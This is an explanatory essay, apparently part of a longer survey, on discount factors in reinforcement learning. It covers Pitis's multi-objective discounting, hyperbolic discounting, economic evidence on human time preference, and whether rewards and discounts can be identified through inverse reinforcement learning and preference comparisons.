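Pitis proves that no combined reward and discount avoids this problem in general. He assumes that the individual and combined preferences all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, and that the combined preferences rank two options equally whenever every individual is indifferent between them. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the individual values, with fixed weights. Pitis also requires the method of combining to work for any individual preferences and to take everyone into account.

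The core of the proof uses two pairs of policies. The patient person is indifferent between the first pair and the impatient one is not, so the combined preference comes entirely from the impatient person. If both policies are delayed by one step, the strength of her preference is multiplied by her discount, 0.5, so the combined discount must be 0.5. Only the patient person has a preference between the second pair, so by the same argument the combined discount must be 0.9. No constant discount can therefore represent the combined preferences.

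The argument applies separately to each state and action, so transition-dependent discounts don't avoid the problem. The individuals' objectives can be combined if their discounts are equal, or if the designer decides that one rate of time preference is correct and uses it for everyone. Pitis leaves open whether a correct rate exists.

### What it costs to remember

He fixes this by letting the weights depend on the past. The agent keeps one extra number for each objective and multiplies it at every step by the ratio of that objective's discount to the combined discount. The combined discount cancels out, so its value doesn't affect the total. After one step of the work-and-play example, play effectively has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Starting work now is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing again first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

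Storing one number per objective takes much less memory than storing the whole history, which can take exponentially many states, but it can still make the state space infinite. With a combined discount of 0.9, the factor for play shrinks to 5/9 of its size at every step and never repeats a value, so an environment with one state becomes one with infinitely many. The reward for playing also changes over time, so it is no longer Markov in the original state. The combined discount doesn't affect the total from the start, but it does affect how values after different histories compare. Pitis regards the choice of combined discount as a normative question and doesn't answer it.

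The remedy also fixes the weights for all later steps at the first step. After ten steps, the weight of play relative to work has fallen to (5/9)¹⁰, or about 0.3%, of its starting value. If the weights represent two people, the robot has almost stopped serving the impatient one, even if she is still as impatient as she was at the start.

Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, which moves the weights part of the way back to their original values at each step. A parameter η sets how much of the old plan the agent keeps. He tested it in a version of the example where the agent's preferences gradually shift from constant play towards playing once every ten steps. With η = 1, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 under its preferences at the first step. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every ten steps, which is worth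 3.105 under those same preferences. With η = 0, it plays for the first five steps, and the value falls to 2.635. Lowering η from 1 to 0.9 therefore reduces the value by about 3% while giving the agent's later preferences some influence.

### Hyperbolic discounting as a mixture

Averaging over every possible discount gives a well-known curve. Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward at delay t a weight of 1/(1+kt), where k sets how quickly the weight falls. Since the integral of γⁿ from 0 to 1 is 1/(n+1), putting n = kt gives

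1/(1+kt) = ∫₀¹ γ^(kt) dγ

For k = 1, hyperbolic discounting is therefore the plain average of all exponential discounts with factors between 0 and 1. The weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The ratio of each weight to the one before it rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on, so plans can reverse as they did for the robot with two owners. Hyperbolic weights are also a special case of the earlier curve for a process that stops at an unknown rate.

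The identity is useful because it applies to values as well as weights. The hyperbolic value of a policy is the average of its values at all the exponential discounts, so an agent can approximate it by estimating ordinary discounted values at several discounts and averaging them. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) combines these two ideas, and *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites it.

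The approach requires all the values to be for the same policy, but an agent that learns the best behaviour separately for each discount ends up with a different policy for each. A finite set of discounts also matches the hyperbola only for a limited number of steps. With k = 1 and the ten discounts 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95, the average weight at step 10 is 0.087, close to the correct 0.091. At step 100 it is 0.0006, about a seventeenth of the correct 0.0099. The full hyperbola has an infinite total weight, so a reward of 1 at every step has an infinite return, which is one of the problems discounting was meant to avoid.

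### Limits that have little to do with time

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies three kinds of task that Markov rewards mostly cannot express. Its theorems use a constant γ, and for tasks with several objectives or risk aversion, they compare objectives only at the same γ. The theorems therefore don't show whether a different discount would help, which depends on the task.

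Some tasks combine several reward functions. Skalse and Abate prove that if a single Markov reward function ranks policies the same way as the combination, then so does some weighted sum of the original reward functions. A single Markov reward function therefore cannot express most other ways of combining them, such as maximising the lowest return, or maximising one return and using another only to break ties.

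Suppose a robot with one state serves one person with probability p at each step and another person otherwise, and each gets a reward of 1 when served. Maximising the lower of their two returns means choosing p = 0.5. Under a single reward function that gives c for serving the first person and d for serving the second, the expected return is (pc + (1−p)d)/(1−γ). This is a straight line in p for any γ, so it can't peak at p = 0.5. Giving the two actions different discounts below 1 turns the line into a curve, but it still only rises or only falls.

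A risk-averse person might prefer a certain return of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists model this by applying a function that rises more and more slowly, such as a logarithm, to the return. Skalse and Abate prove that for γ of at least 0.5, if two Markov reward functions rank all sequences of states and actions the same way, their returns can differ only in zero point and unit. Switching to another Markov reward function therefore can't reproduce the effect of the logarithm. They note that exceptions can exist if only some sequences are possible, but the designer needs detailed knowledge of the environment to use them.

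For one common form of risk aversion, however, a transition-dependent discount is enough. Suppose a person cares about the undiscounted total G and has the utility 1 − e^(−αG), where a larger α means more aversion to risk. If the next reward is r and the later ones add up to H, then

1 − e^(−α(r+H)) = (1 − e^(−αr)) + e^(−αr) · (1 − e^(−αH))

This is the recursion from earlier, with a reward of 1 − e^(−αr) and a discount of e^(−αr). At α = 0.1, the certain 5 is worth 0.39 and the gamble 0.33, so the agent makes the cautious choice. The discount is 0.61 on a step with a reward of 5 and 1 on a step with no reward, so a constant γ can't replace it. This discount makes further rewards count for less once the agent has collected some, regardless of delay.

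The trick works only because, with this utility function, past rewards don't affect how the person feels about the next gamble. With a logarithmic utility function they do, because someone with more money minds a given loss less. The agent then has to remember its total reward so far, and no choice of discount removes that need.

Skalse and Abate's last group is modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. An example is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. Skalse and Abate prove that in any one environment, some ordinary reward function ranks policies correctly, but no single reward function does so in every environment unless the dependence on possibilities makes no real difference.

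Changing the discount doesn't make every preference expressible. Suppose a robot's owner wants it to be in the garden if it can get back to the hall, and to stay in the hall otherwise. In one house the garden gate opens both ways, and in another it only lets the robot out. Staying in the hall forever produces the same states and actions in both houses, and so does going to the garden and staying there. Any reward function with any discounts therefore gives each policy the same return in both houses, but the owner prefers the garden policy in the first house and the hall policy in the second.

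A designer who knows which house the robot is in can write a suitable reward function for it. Skalse and Abate consider this unsatisfactory, because she would have to list every state from which the robot can return, and the point of reinforcement learning is to give agents tasks in environments that nobody has mapped. They note that specialised algorithms already exist for some tasks of each of the three kinds. They also suggest that if an objective is a smooth function of several returns, an agent could improve it directly by gradient methods, without first reducing it to a single reward.

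## How people value the future, and whether a discount fits

A fixed discount rules out some preferences about time, but this matters only if people hold those preferences. Economists began studying how people value the future long before anyone trained agents, and they started from the same formula.

### Where the constant rate came from

In 1937 the economist Paul Samuelson published a five-page article in which a person ranks plans by a discounted sum:

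U = Σ (1/(1+ρ))ᵏ · u(cₖ)

Here cₖ is what she consumes k years from now, u is the satisfaction it gives her at that time, and ρ is her discount rate. If u is the reward and γ = 1/(1+ρ), this is the discounted return used in reinforcement learning. For example, a discount rate of 25% a year gives γ = 0.8.

Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of utility, and he denied that the sum measured their welfare. Fiévet (2022), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson's article was mainly about how to measure utility and dealt with choices over time only indirectly. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans derived the formula from a set of axioms, which made it look better founded. But according to Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Koopmans only wanted to show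 that under certain conditions a person logically has to prefer earlier satisfaction. They think economists adopted the formula without evidence that it described people, because it was simple and looked like compound interest.

Earlier economists had given several reasons why people care more or less about the future. In 1834, John Rae listed the wish to leave something to one's heirs, self-restraint, the uncertainty of life, and the excitement of a pleasure within reach. Samuelson's formula combines all of these into a single number, ρ.

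### Why a constant rate keeps plans consistent

The best argument for a constant rate comes from Strotz (1955), *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He imagined a person who has a fixed stock to consume over some period and weights each future date by how far away it is. She makes the best plan by today's weights, but when she reconsiders it later, the remaining dates are closer and their weights have changed. Strotz proved that she will always confirm her original plan only if the weight shrinks at a constant rate, as γᵗ does. Then the importance of 1958 relative to 1957 is the same whether she judges it in 1956 or in 1957.

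Frederick and colleagues note that someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but also prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. No constant daily γ fits both choices. The first compares 110γ³¹ with 100γ³⁰, and the second compares 110γ with 100. These are the same comparison, since dividing the first pair by γ³⁰ gives the second. Economists often model such a person as giving weight 1 to today and βδᵏ to k days from now. If β is 0.8 and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore over a month, $110 tomorrow is worth $88 to her today, so she prefers $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is also worth $88, and $100 in 30 days is worth $80, so she plans to wait for the $110. If she weighs the future the same way on day 30, she will take the $100 instead.

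Experimenters have found this pattern in people and pigeons. However, Frederick and colleagues note that the human studies asked about both pairs at the same time and didn't bring people back after thirty days to see whether they had changed their minds.

Strotz saw no reason to expect people to discount at a constant rate, and he thought people whose plans keep changing are irrational only if they ignore the problem. A person who expects to change her mind can bind herself in advance or choose the best plan among those she will actually carry out.

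His theorem is about weights that depend on delay. Weights that depend on the calendar date, such as a high weight on champagne on one's birthday, can have any pattern without causing inconsistency, because they don't change as the date approaches. The same is true of the transition-dependent discounts from the previous section, since a step near a staircase keeps its discount however close the robot is to it. Consistency therefore rules out discount rates that decline with delay, but it doesn't require a single constant γ.

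### What people choose

The economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would need later to make up for not receiving $15 now. The yearly factors in the last column treat dollars as if they were units of reward.

| Delay | Median answer | Implied yearly γ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $20 | 0.03 |
| 1 year | $50 | 0.30 |
| 10 years | $100 | 0.83 |

Many other studies found that people discount short delays at higher yearly rates than long ones. But when the psychologist Daniel Read asked about a 24-month interval and the three eight-month intervals within it, the rates for the three short intervals were about equal, so people weren't more patient about later periods. Together, those three rates implied more discounting than people applied to the whole 24 months. Dividing up a delay seems to make people discount it more, which could explain a table like Thaler's even if the rate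 doesn't fall for later periods. Frederick and colleagues also compared average rates across studies and found that they didn't decline further with longer delays once studies with average delays of a year or less were excluded.

Across dozens of studies, Frederick and colleagues found yearly discount rates from −6% to infinity, and the range hadn't narrowed as methods developed. Some of this variation comes from the wording of the question. When researchers asked what sum in thirty years would be as good as $100 today, the median answer was $10,000, which implies a yearly γ of 0.86 and an effective horizon of about 7 years. When they asked what sum today would be as good as $100 in thirty years, the median was $50, which implies a γ of 0.98 and a horizon of about 44 years.

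*The globalizability of temporal discounting*, a much larger study by Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), tested these patterns on 13,629 people in 61 countries. In the United States, participants chose between $500 now and $550 in a year, and those who took the $500 then saw offers of $600 and $750. Elsewhere, the amounts were similar fractions of local incomes. Further questions tested for departures from Samuelson's formula, such as taking $500 now over $550 in a year but preferring $550 in two years to $500 in one.

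Discounting appeared in every country, and differences between countries explained at most 20% of the variation in how much people discounted. Of the participants, 54% showed at least one departure from the formula. The most common departure was discounting gains more than losses, which 40% showed, so fewer than half showed the reversal over time that most directly contradicts a constant γ.

The other participants don't necessarily have a constant γ, because someone who always takes the immediate money shows no reversal, whatever the shape of her discounting. High inflation, for example, was associated with more discounting but fewer departures of most kinds. The choices were also hypothetical, and the researchers excluded almost half of the original responses, many for failing an attention check or answering too quickly.

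The evidence against using one γ for everyone is much stronger than the evidence about any one person's discount curve. The γ values that engineers use can be far from any human rate. At Thaler's one-year rate, money loses half its value in about seven months, while a robot that takes 20 actions a second with γ = 0.99 discounts a reward by half in under four seconds.

Some preferences don't fit any γ. Loewenstein and Prelec asked people whether they would rather have dinner at a fancy French restaurant on the first or third of five Saturdays. 89% chose the third when they would eat at home on the fifth, but only 51% did when they would have a lobster dinner on the fifth, so at least 38% switched. In a discounted sum, the fifth Saturday adds the same amount to both plans and can't affect the choice between them. A designer who wants an agent to space out treats this way has to include past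 treats in the state.

### Impatience or something else

Even a person who doesn't care when she receives satisfaction can have good reasons to take money early. If she can earn interest, $100 now may grow into more than the later sum on offer. She may also expect inflation, expect to be richer later and need the money less, or doubt that the later payment will arrive.

Curved utility has a similar effect. Suppose someone is indifferent between $100 now and $200 in a year, which looks like a discount rate of 100%. If her satisfaction grows with the square root of the amount, the $200 gives her only 1.41 times as much satisfaction as the $100, and her rate is 41%. Frederick and colleagues knew of only one study that measured people's utility functions and corrected for them. The correction substantially lowered discount rates. People usually seem to discount small sums more than large ones,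 and the correction also made this difference much smaller.

An experiment in the Netherlands suggests that certainty matters too. Of the people who chose between 100 florins immediately and 110 in a month, 82% took the immediate money. In another group, where each option had a 50% chance of paying out, 39% chose the immediate one. The delay was the same for both groups, so a fixed dislike of waiting a month can't explain the difference.

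In another study, people who had lived through three-digit inflation imagined that a "financially solid" institute owed them money but was temporarily short of funds. Their answers implied yearly discount rates of 9% to 60%. Frederick and colleagues think there might be no pure time preference left after accounting for such influences. Ruggeri and colleagues likewise regard preferring money now as a rational response to a bad financial environment, although they didn't test people's beliefs about risk directly.

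Doubts about being paid are a poor explanation for the choices people made during a downsizing of the US military. More than 60,000 people chose between a lump sum and yearly payments, which were generally worth the same at a discount rate of 17.5%. The market interest rate was 7%, and the government guaranteed the payments, though not against inflation. Over half of the officers and over 90% of the enlisted personnel took the lump sum. Some may have done so because they couldn't borrow at 7%.

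A designer who copies a measured discount rate into γ can count the same reason for discounting twice. Say a customer values a parcel due next year at 90% of one due today, only because she thinks one parcel in ten gets lost. If the transition probabilities already include that loss and the designer also sets the yearly γ to 0.9, the agent values the later parcel at 81%. Risk belongs in the transitions and diminishing satisfaction in the reward function, so only a remaining preference for having the same satisfaction sooner is a reason to lower γ.

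### Which time preference an aligned agent should have

If some real impatience does remain, one answer is that the agent should copy it, because it's the person's life and her judgement about it counts. Frederick and colleagues point out that people usually don't regard their departures from Samuelson's formula as mistakes, even after someone explains them. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that if few of my present hopes and attachments will survive in my distant future self, it isn't irrational for me to care about that self less. This would justify some impatience, but it doesn't seem to explain the impatience that researchers measure, since Frederick found no link between people's discount rates for money and how stable they felt their identity to be.

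Copying a person's discounting also requires a flexible objective space. At minimum, the designer must be able to choose γ separately for each person. If someone discounts gains faster than losses even after correcting for curved utility, the agent has to combine two discount rates for one person, the same problem Pitis's robot has with two owners. And if the person's weights depend on delay and don't decline at a constant rate, the designer has to decide whether the agent keeps today's weights, which requires a clock in the state, or adopts the person's new preferences each day and abandons its earlier plans.

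Another answer is to follow the plan that the person endorses on reflection. People sometimes act against their own future impatience. In an experiment by Ariely and Wertenbroch, executive students at MIT set their own deadlines for three papers, with a penalty of 1% for each day late. They could have made all three due at the end of the semester, but many chose earlier deadlines. Frederick and colleagues point out that someone may pour away her vodka so that she can't drink it tomorrow, but a person who wants a drink now rarely makes sure she'll have one tomorrow.

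For the person who plans to wait for the $110, this could mean dropping β and keeping δ. An ordinary discounted objective can then represent her if the designer can set γ to δ. But reflection doesn't always lead to Samuelson's formula. In a study by Loewenstein and Sicherman, people preferred a rising wage to a falling one with the same total, even after being told that the falling wage, with suitable saving, would let them consume more in every year.

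It is also not obvious that reflection should remove time inconsistency. *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency* (Galperti and Strulovici, 2013) argues that a truly forward-looking person cares about her overall well-being in every future period, including how she will then feel about her own future, and that this makes her time-inconsistent. For example, suppose her well-being today is today's satisfaction plus 0.4 times tomorrow's well-being, 0.16 times the next day's, and so on. Satisfaction two days from now counts once through that day's well-being, for 0.16, and again through tomorrow's well-being, for 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The weights on satisfaction are therefore 1, 0.4, 0.32, 0.256 and so on, falling by 60% on the first day and 20% on each later day.

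If a person's preferences change, the designer also has to choose which day's considered preferences count, since a perfectly consistent agent keeps following those of the first day. Judging policies by their average value over all days is fairer to later selves, but Pitis points out that it can miss improvements that leave those selves no worse off. In his work-and-play example, the best fixed policy by that standard is to work forever, although playing once at the start would be better for the first day and no worse for any later one.

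The last answer is that an aligned agent should have no pure time preference, meaning it should not discount later enjoyments merely because they come later. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey rejected such discounting in 1928. The economist Arthur Pigou blamed it on a defect in our ability to see ahead, and if he was right, an agent that discounted the same way would be copying our error.

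Some economists have objected that a person with no time preference would postpone everything. If her grain grew by 5% a year, waiting another year would always give her more to eat, so she would never eat. Frederick and colleagues answer that this assumes she lives forever and never gets less out of an extra meal. If neither were true, she would spread her meals over her lifetime.

Without discounting, an agent that lasts forever and earns reward in proportion to the grain it eats could still accumulate infinite total reward, so a designer who agrees with Ramsey can't set γ = 1 everywhere. In endless tasks she needs another criterion, such as average reward. Ramsey's position would also give Pitis's two owners a common discount factor, but it would overrule them both. At γ = 1, their robot would give up 1 unit of reward now for 1.01 units a hundred steps later, although even the more patient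 owner, with γ = 0.9, values the later amount at less than 0.0001 units now.

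## Whether reward and discount can be learned together

People differ so much in how they value the future that a designer may want to learn both the discount and the rewards from a person's choices. A larger set of pairs (R, γ) is more likely to contain an aligned objective, but it can also make the right pair harder to identify.

Suppose a robot's owner is indifferent between getting a small parcel now and a large one after five steps. Then

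r(small) = γ⁵ · r(large)

This is one equation with two unknowns, γ and the ratio of the two rewards. Her answer is consistent with γ = 0.9 if the large parcel is worth 1.69 times as much as the small one, and with γ = 0.99 if it is worth 1.05 times as much. Delaying both parcels by another ten steps multiplies both sides by γ¹⁰, so asking her about that choice would test whether her discount is constant but would not help determine its value.

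A better question changes only the delay of the large parcel. Suppose she is indifferent between the large parcel after ten steps and a 59% chance of the small one now. Then 0.59 · r(small) = γ¹⁰ · r(large). Dividing this by the first equation gives 0.59 = γ⁵, so her γ is 0.9 and r(large)/r(small) is 1.69.

This works only if the parcels keep their value. If the large one contains food that loses 5% of its value per step, her answers give us 0.95γ rather than γ, so her actual γ is about 0.947. We can't separate impatience from spoilage using only her choices between these two parcels.

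### Learning from one person's behaviour

Often an observer can't ask such questions and has to work from what someone does. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. It needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent's rewards lead to its actions. If the observer assumes only that the agent acts optimally, a reward of 0 everywhere explains any behaviour, because every policy is optimal under that reward.

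A common alternative assumes that the agent picks better actions more often, with the probability of each action proportional to e^(Q/λ). Here Q is the value of taking that action and λ sets how random the agent's choices are. We can then infer the difference between two actions' values from how often the agent picks each one.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what an observer can learn from this model if she knows γ, λ, the transition probabilities and the agent's exact policy π. They proved that for any list of state values v, exactly one reward function produces both that policy and those values:

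R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)]

The observer can therefore freely choose one number per state. With ten states and four actions, the observer has 40 rewards to find, but the policy gives only 30 independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1.

The theorem holds for every γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1, so whatever γ an observer assumes, some reward function reproduces the behaviour perfectly. She therefore can't learn anything about an agent's discount factor from its behaviour in one environment unless she can rule out some reward functions.

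For example, suppose an agent at a fork can take a small parcel (reward 1) or walk five steps to a large one (reward 2). Its γ is 0.99, its λ is 1, and all other rewards are 0. The large parcel's discounted value is 1.90, so the agent picks it e^0.90 ≈ 2.46 times as often as the small one. An observer who knows the small parcel's reward but wrongly assumes γ = 0.9 can explain these choices with a reward of 3.22 for the large parcel.

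Her predictions are correct at this fork, and a second agent that imitates the first will do fine there. But if the walk is lengthened to 20 steps, the large parcel is still worth 1.64 to the agent, but only 0.39 under the observer's inferred reward and discount. She therefore wrongly predicts that the agent will usually take the small parcel.

### Learning from several people

A second agent with the same rewards but a different discount can remove the ambiguity. Suppose it has γ = 0.9 and picks the large parcel 1.20 times as often as the small one. An observer who knows both discounts can take the logarithms of 1.20 and 2.46 and write

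0.590 · r(large) − r(small) = 0.181

0.951 · r(large) − r(small) = 0.902

The solution is the correct one, 2 for the large parcel and 1 for the small one.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version. If two agents share a reward function and their discounts and transition probabilities are known, their policies determine the reward function up to an added constant, provided that the two decision problems are "value-distinguishing". This means that changing the state values the observer assumes for each agent can alter the reward function in the same way for both only if one agent's values all change by the same amount. The condition fails if actions don't affect where the agents go. If the two discounts are nearly equal, the equations are almost the same, and small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the rewards. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts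 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for two agents and for three, again with known discounts.

If the observer guesses the discounts wrongly, she may not be able to tell from the data. With 0.8 and 0.95 instead of 0.9 and 0.99, the two equations at the fork still have a solution, 1.62 for the large parcel and 0.35 for the small one. This solution fits both agents' behavior perfectly, but it makes the large parcel worth 4.6 times as much as the small one instead of twice.

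Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, tried to learn the discount factors as well as the reward. They assume that several experts share one reward function but that each has a different, unknown γ. They motivate this partly with intensive care, where some doctors take patients off ventilators more aggressively than others, and interpret the more aggressive approach as a smaller discount factor.

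They show that with the wrong discounts, there may be no reward function that reproduces the experts' policies, or exactly one (up to a constant), which is wrong. With more experts, it is more likely that no reward function fits the wrong discounts, because each new expert adds an equation for every state and action but only one unknown value per state and one unknown discount.

The experiments used three small simulated tasks with three experts each. A search over discounts at intervals of 0.01 found a fitting reward function only at the true values. When one task had only two experts, every combination of discounts had exactly one fitting reward function, and about 40% of these reward functions generalised poorly to new tasks.

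These are favourable conditions, because the observer knows the policies exactly and every expert has a constant γ. If she has only estimates of the policies, she has to accept approximate fits, which allows more wrong answers. In one task, one of the paper's two algorithms learned discounts of about 0, 0.35 and 1. These ranked the experts correctly but didn't match their true discounts. The learned rewards still transferred well, with an average error of at most 0.04 in five of the six combinations of algorithm and task, and 0.21 in the other.

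The assumption that experts share the same rewards is harder to accept. A doctor who worries more about the complications of long ventilation would take patients off the ventilator early, as an impatient doctor would, so this method would wrongly classify her as impatient. Yao and colleagues leave the case of experts with different rewards to future work.

Another option is to fix the rewards and learn only the discount. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* describes a method that records when a person switches from one action to another and assumes that the person values both actions equally at that moment. It then adjusts the parameters of a discount function to make the two values as close as possible. This makes sense if the experimenter has good reason to think she knows the rewards.

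### Why a learned reward has to keep its discount

The free number per state matters most when someone takes a learned reward function and uses it with another discount. Let Φ(s) be any function that assigns a number to each state, and change the rewards to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change is known as potential shaping. Along a trajectory, the added terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) at step 0, then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) at step 1, and so on. Each positive term cancels the next negative one, and for γ below 1 only −Φ(s₀) remains. The returns of all trajectories from the same starting state therefore change by the same amount, so no ranking changes.

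At another discount γ′ the terms don't cancel completely. The added reward splits into two parts:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − γ′)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is potential shaping for γ′, so it does not change which policies are optimal under γ′. The rest is a spurious reward of (γ − γ′)Φ(s′) at every step. It has the same form as the earlier correction that kept a policy optimal under a new discount, but here nobody has chosen Φ for that purpose.

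Suppose a robot moves freely between a storeroom and a workshop, and its owner wants it in the workshop. Her true reward is 1 for each step that ends in the workshop and 0 otherwise. An observer learning rewards at γ = 0.9 happens to arrive at a version of this reward with Φ = 20 for the workshop and 0 for the storeroom.

| Step | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the storeroom | 0 | 0 |
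| Storeroom to workshop | 1 | 19 |
| Stay in the workshop | 1 | −1 |
| Workshop to storeroom | 0 | −20 |

At γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in the storeroom gets 19 − 9 = 10 for moving to the workshop and staying there, as it would with the true rewards, and 0 for staying put. At γ = 0.99, the same move is worth 19 − 99 = −80, so the robot stays in the storeroom, even though the true rewards favour the workshop at both discounts. The spurious reward is (0.9 − 0.99) × 20 = −1.8 per step in the workshop, which outweighs the true reward of 1. The robot chooses wrongly once γ′ exceeds 0.95.

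With a smaller Φ, such as 5, the robot would still go to the workshop at a discount factor of 0.99. An algorithm that prefers small or simple rewards may avoid the problem, but it can't determine which Φ is right from the behaviour it observed at 0.9.

Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the observer assumes the wrong γ, the learned reward function may have different optimal policies from the true one when both use the same discount. This can happen in any environment where actions make a difference, even with unlimited data. The result applies to behavioural models in which shaping doesn't affect behaviour, including the standard ones. By contrast, a wrong guess about how randomly the agent behaves is harmless in the model where it chooses actions with probability proportional to e^(Q/λ), because the learned reward function still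 ranks all policies correctly.

Despite their result, a reward learned at the wrong discount can still be useful. A designer who trains at the discount she assumed during learning still gets the demonstrator's best policy in the original environment, as the observer at the fork did. Skalse and Abate also require the optimal policies to match exactly, though they presume that a small error in γ usually leads to similar policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) is a later study of how much such errors matter.

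They mention an exception for reward functions that reward a single transition, arguing that the discount then doesn't affect which policies are optimal. This is true in deterministic environments but not in general. Suppose one route to the reward is certain and another is four steps shorter but succeeds only half the time. The certain route is better only if γ⁴ is above 0.5, so γ must be above about 0.84.

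### Learning from people whose discount isn't constant

The results so far assume a constant γ, but many people's choices don't fit that assumption. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study what an observer can learn from such people. In their example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has −16 and enjoying the benefits has 30. The person discounts hyperbolically, with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 on the three steps.

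At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so buying the membership and exercising looks better than going home, which is worth 0. Once she has the membership, exercising is immediate and the remaining plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she would rather go home. What she does depends on how she handles the conflict:

- A **resolute** person sticks to her first plan, so she buys the membership and exercises.
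- A **naïve** person makes a new plan at each step without expecting to change it, so she buys the membership and then goes home.
- A **sophisticated** person foresees that she won't exercise, so she goes home without buying anything.

The same rewards and discounting lead to three different courses of action, so an observer needs to know which kind of person she is watching as well as how that person discounts.

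Even an observer who knows both can't safely use the learned rewards with another discount. Skalse and Abate consider environments that always end within a fixed number of steps. In nearly all of them, for any true reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour in the observed person but has different optimal policies at a constant γ. The exception is when γ equals the weight that the person gives to the next step relative to the current one. As with shaping, the learned rewards may still be right, but no amount of this behaviour can guarantee it.

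This is a serious problem for the idea of following the plan a person endorses on reflection. The person who took $100 on day 30 gave tomorrow a weight of βδ relative to today, and one proposal was to drop β and keep δ. A designer would then learn her rewards from behaviour that includes β and train an agent without it. Because the discount changes between the two steps, her behaviour alone may not determine what the agent should do. The designer could keep the person's own discounting instead, but an agent that discounts like the naïve person would buy gym memberships and not use them.

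### Learning from comparisons

People can also compare behaviour instead of demonstrating it. An experimenter shows someone two short clips, or segments, of an agent's trajectory and asks which she prefers. The usual model gives each segment a score and assumes that she picks segment 1 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(score₂ − score₁))

The algorithm then looks for the rewards that make her answers most likely. Three scores make different assumptions about what she is thinking:

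- **Partial return** is the sum of the rewards in the segment. It assumes that she ignores whatever happens afterwards.
- **Regret** is how much expected return the agent's decisions in the segment lose compared with optimal ones. She prefers less regret, so the score is minus this loss. It assumes that she can recognise good decisions, including ones that turn out badly through bad luck.
- **Bootstrapped return** is the partial return plus a value for the final state. It assumes that she considers what will probably happen next, but her expectations may be wrong.

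Suppose each step costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal, with no discount. Three two-step segments have the following values:

| Segment | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 5 steps away to 3 | −2 | 0 | −5 |
| From 5 steps away to 7 | −2 | 4 | −9 |
| From 10 steps away to 8 | −2 | 0 | −10 |

Partial return doesn't distinguish walking towards the goal from walking away from it. Regret does, but it treats the two segments that approach the goal as equally good. Bootstrapped return favours the one that ends closer.

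*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed the regret model and tested it on a delivery game in a 10×10 grid. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and received a small penalty for each step. Participants first learned the game, with rewards described as dollars, and then compared segments. Removing people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

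The regret model predicted these preferences better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. In other words, the regret model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57%, and the partial return model about 54%. With plenty of data, rewards learned under either model led to nearly optimal policies, but with less data, those learned under the regret model did so more often. The regret model also did better at every data size in 100 simulated tasks where each model learned from preferences it had generated itself.

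The experiment provides good evidence that people look beyond the segment but little evidence about learning a discount, because the game had no discount and the algorithms used γ = 1.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, criticise the regret model for assuming that people understand the environment. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, near the treasure, so she prefers a segment that moves left. A regret-based algorithm given the real layout can fit this preference only by inferring a large reward on the left. A bootstrapped model can fit it by assigning a high value to the leftmost square while keeping the correct rewards.

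They prove that this separation works under two assumptions. The person's preferences over endless futures must come from some reward function, and she must prefer one segment to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it. If a reward function and a list of state values together reproduce all her choices between segments, the reward function also ranks the endless futures correctly. They report that their algorithm recovered rewards efficiently even from choices based on false beliefs. The model also gives the right rewards if people instead judge by partial return, since the state values can then all be 0.

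### Where the discount enters a comparison

Under the partial-return model, the discount matters only within a segment. If a segment is one step long, its score is the reward for that step and doesn't depend on γ. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known uses of human feedback to train language models rely on one-step segments. A designer can't learn from such comparisons which discount to use if the agent later has to act over many steps.

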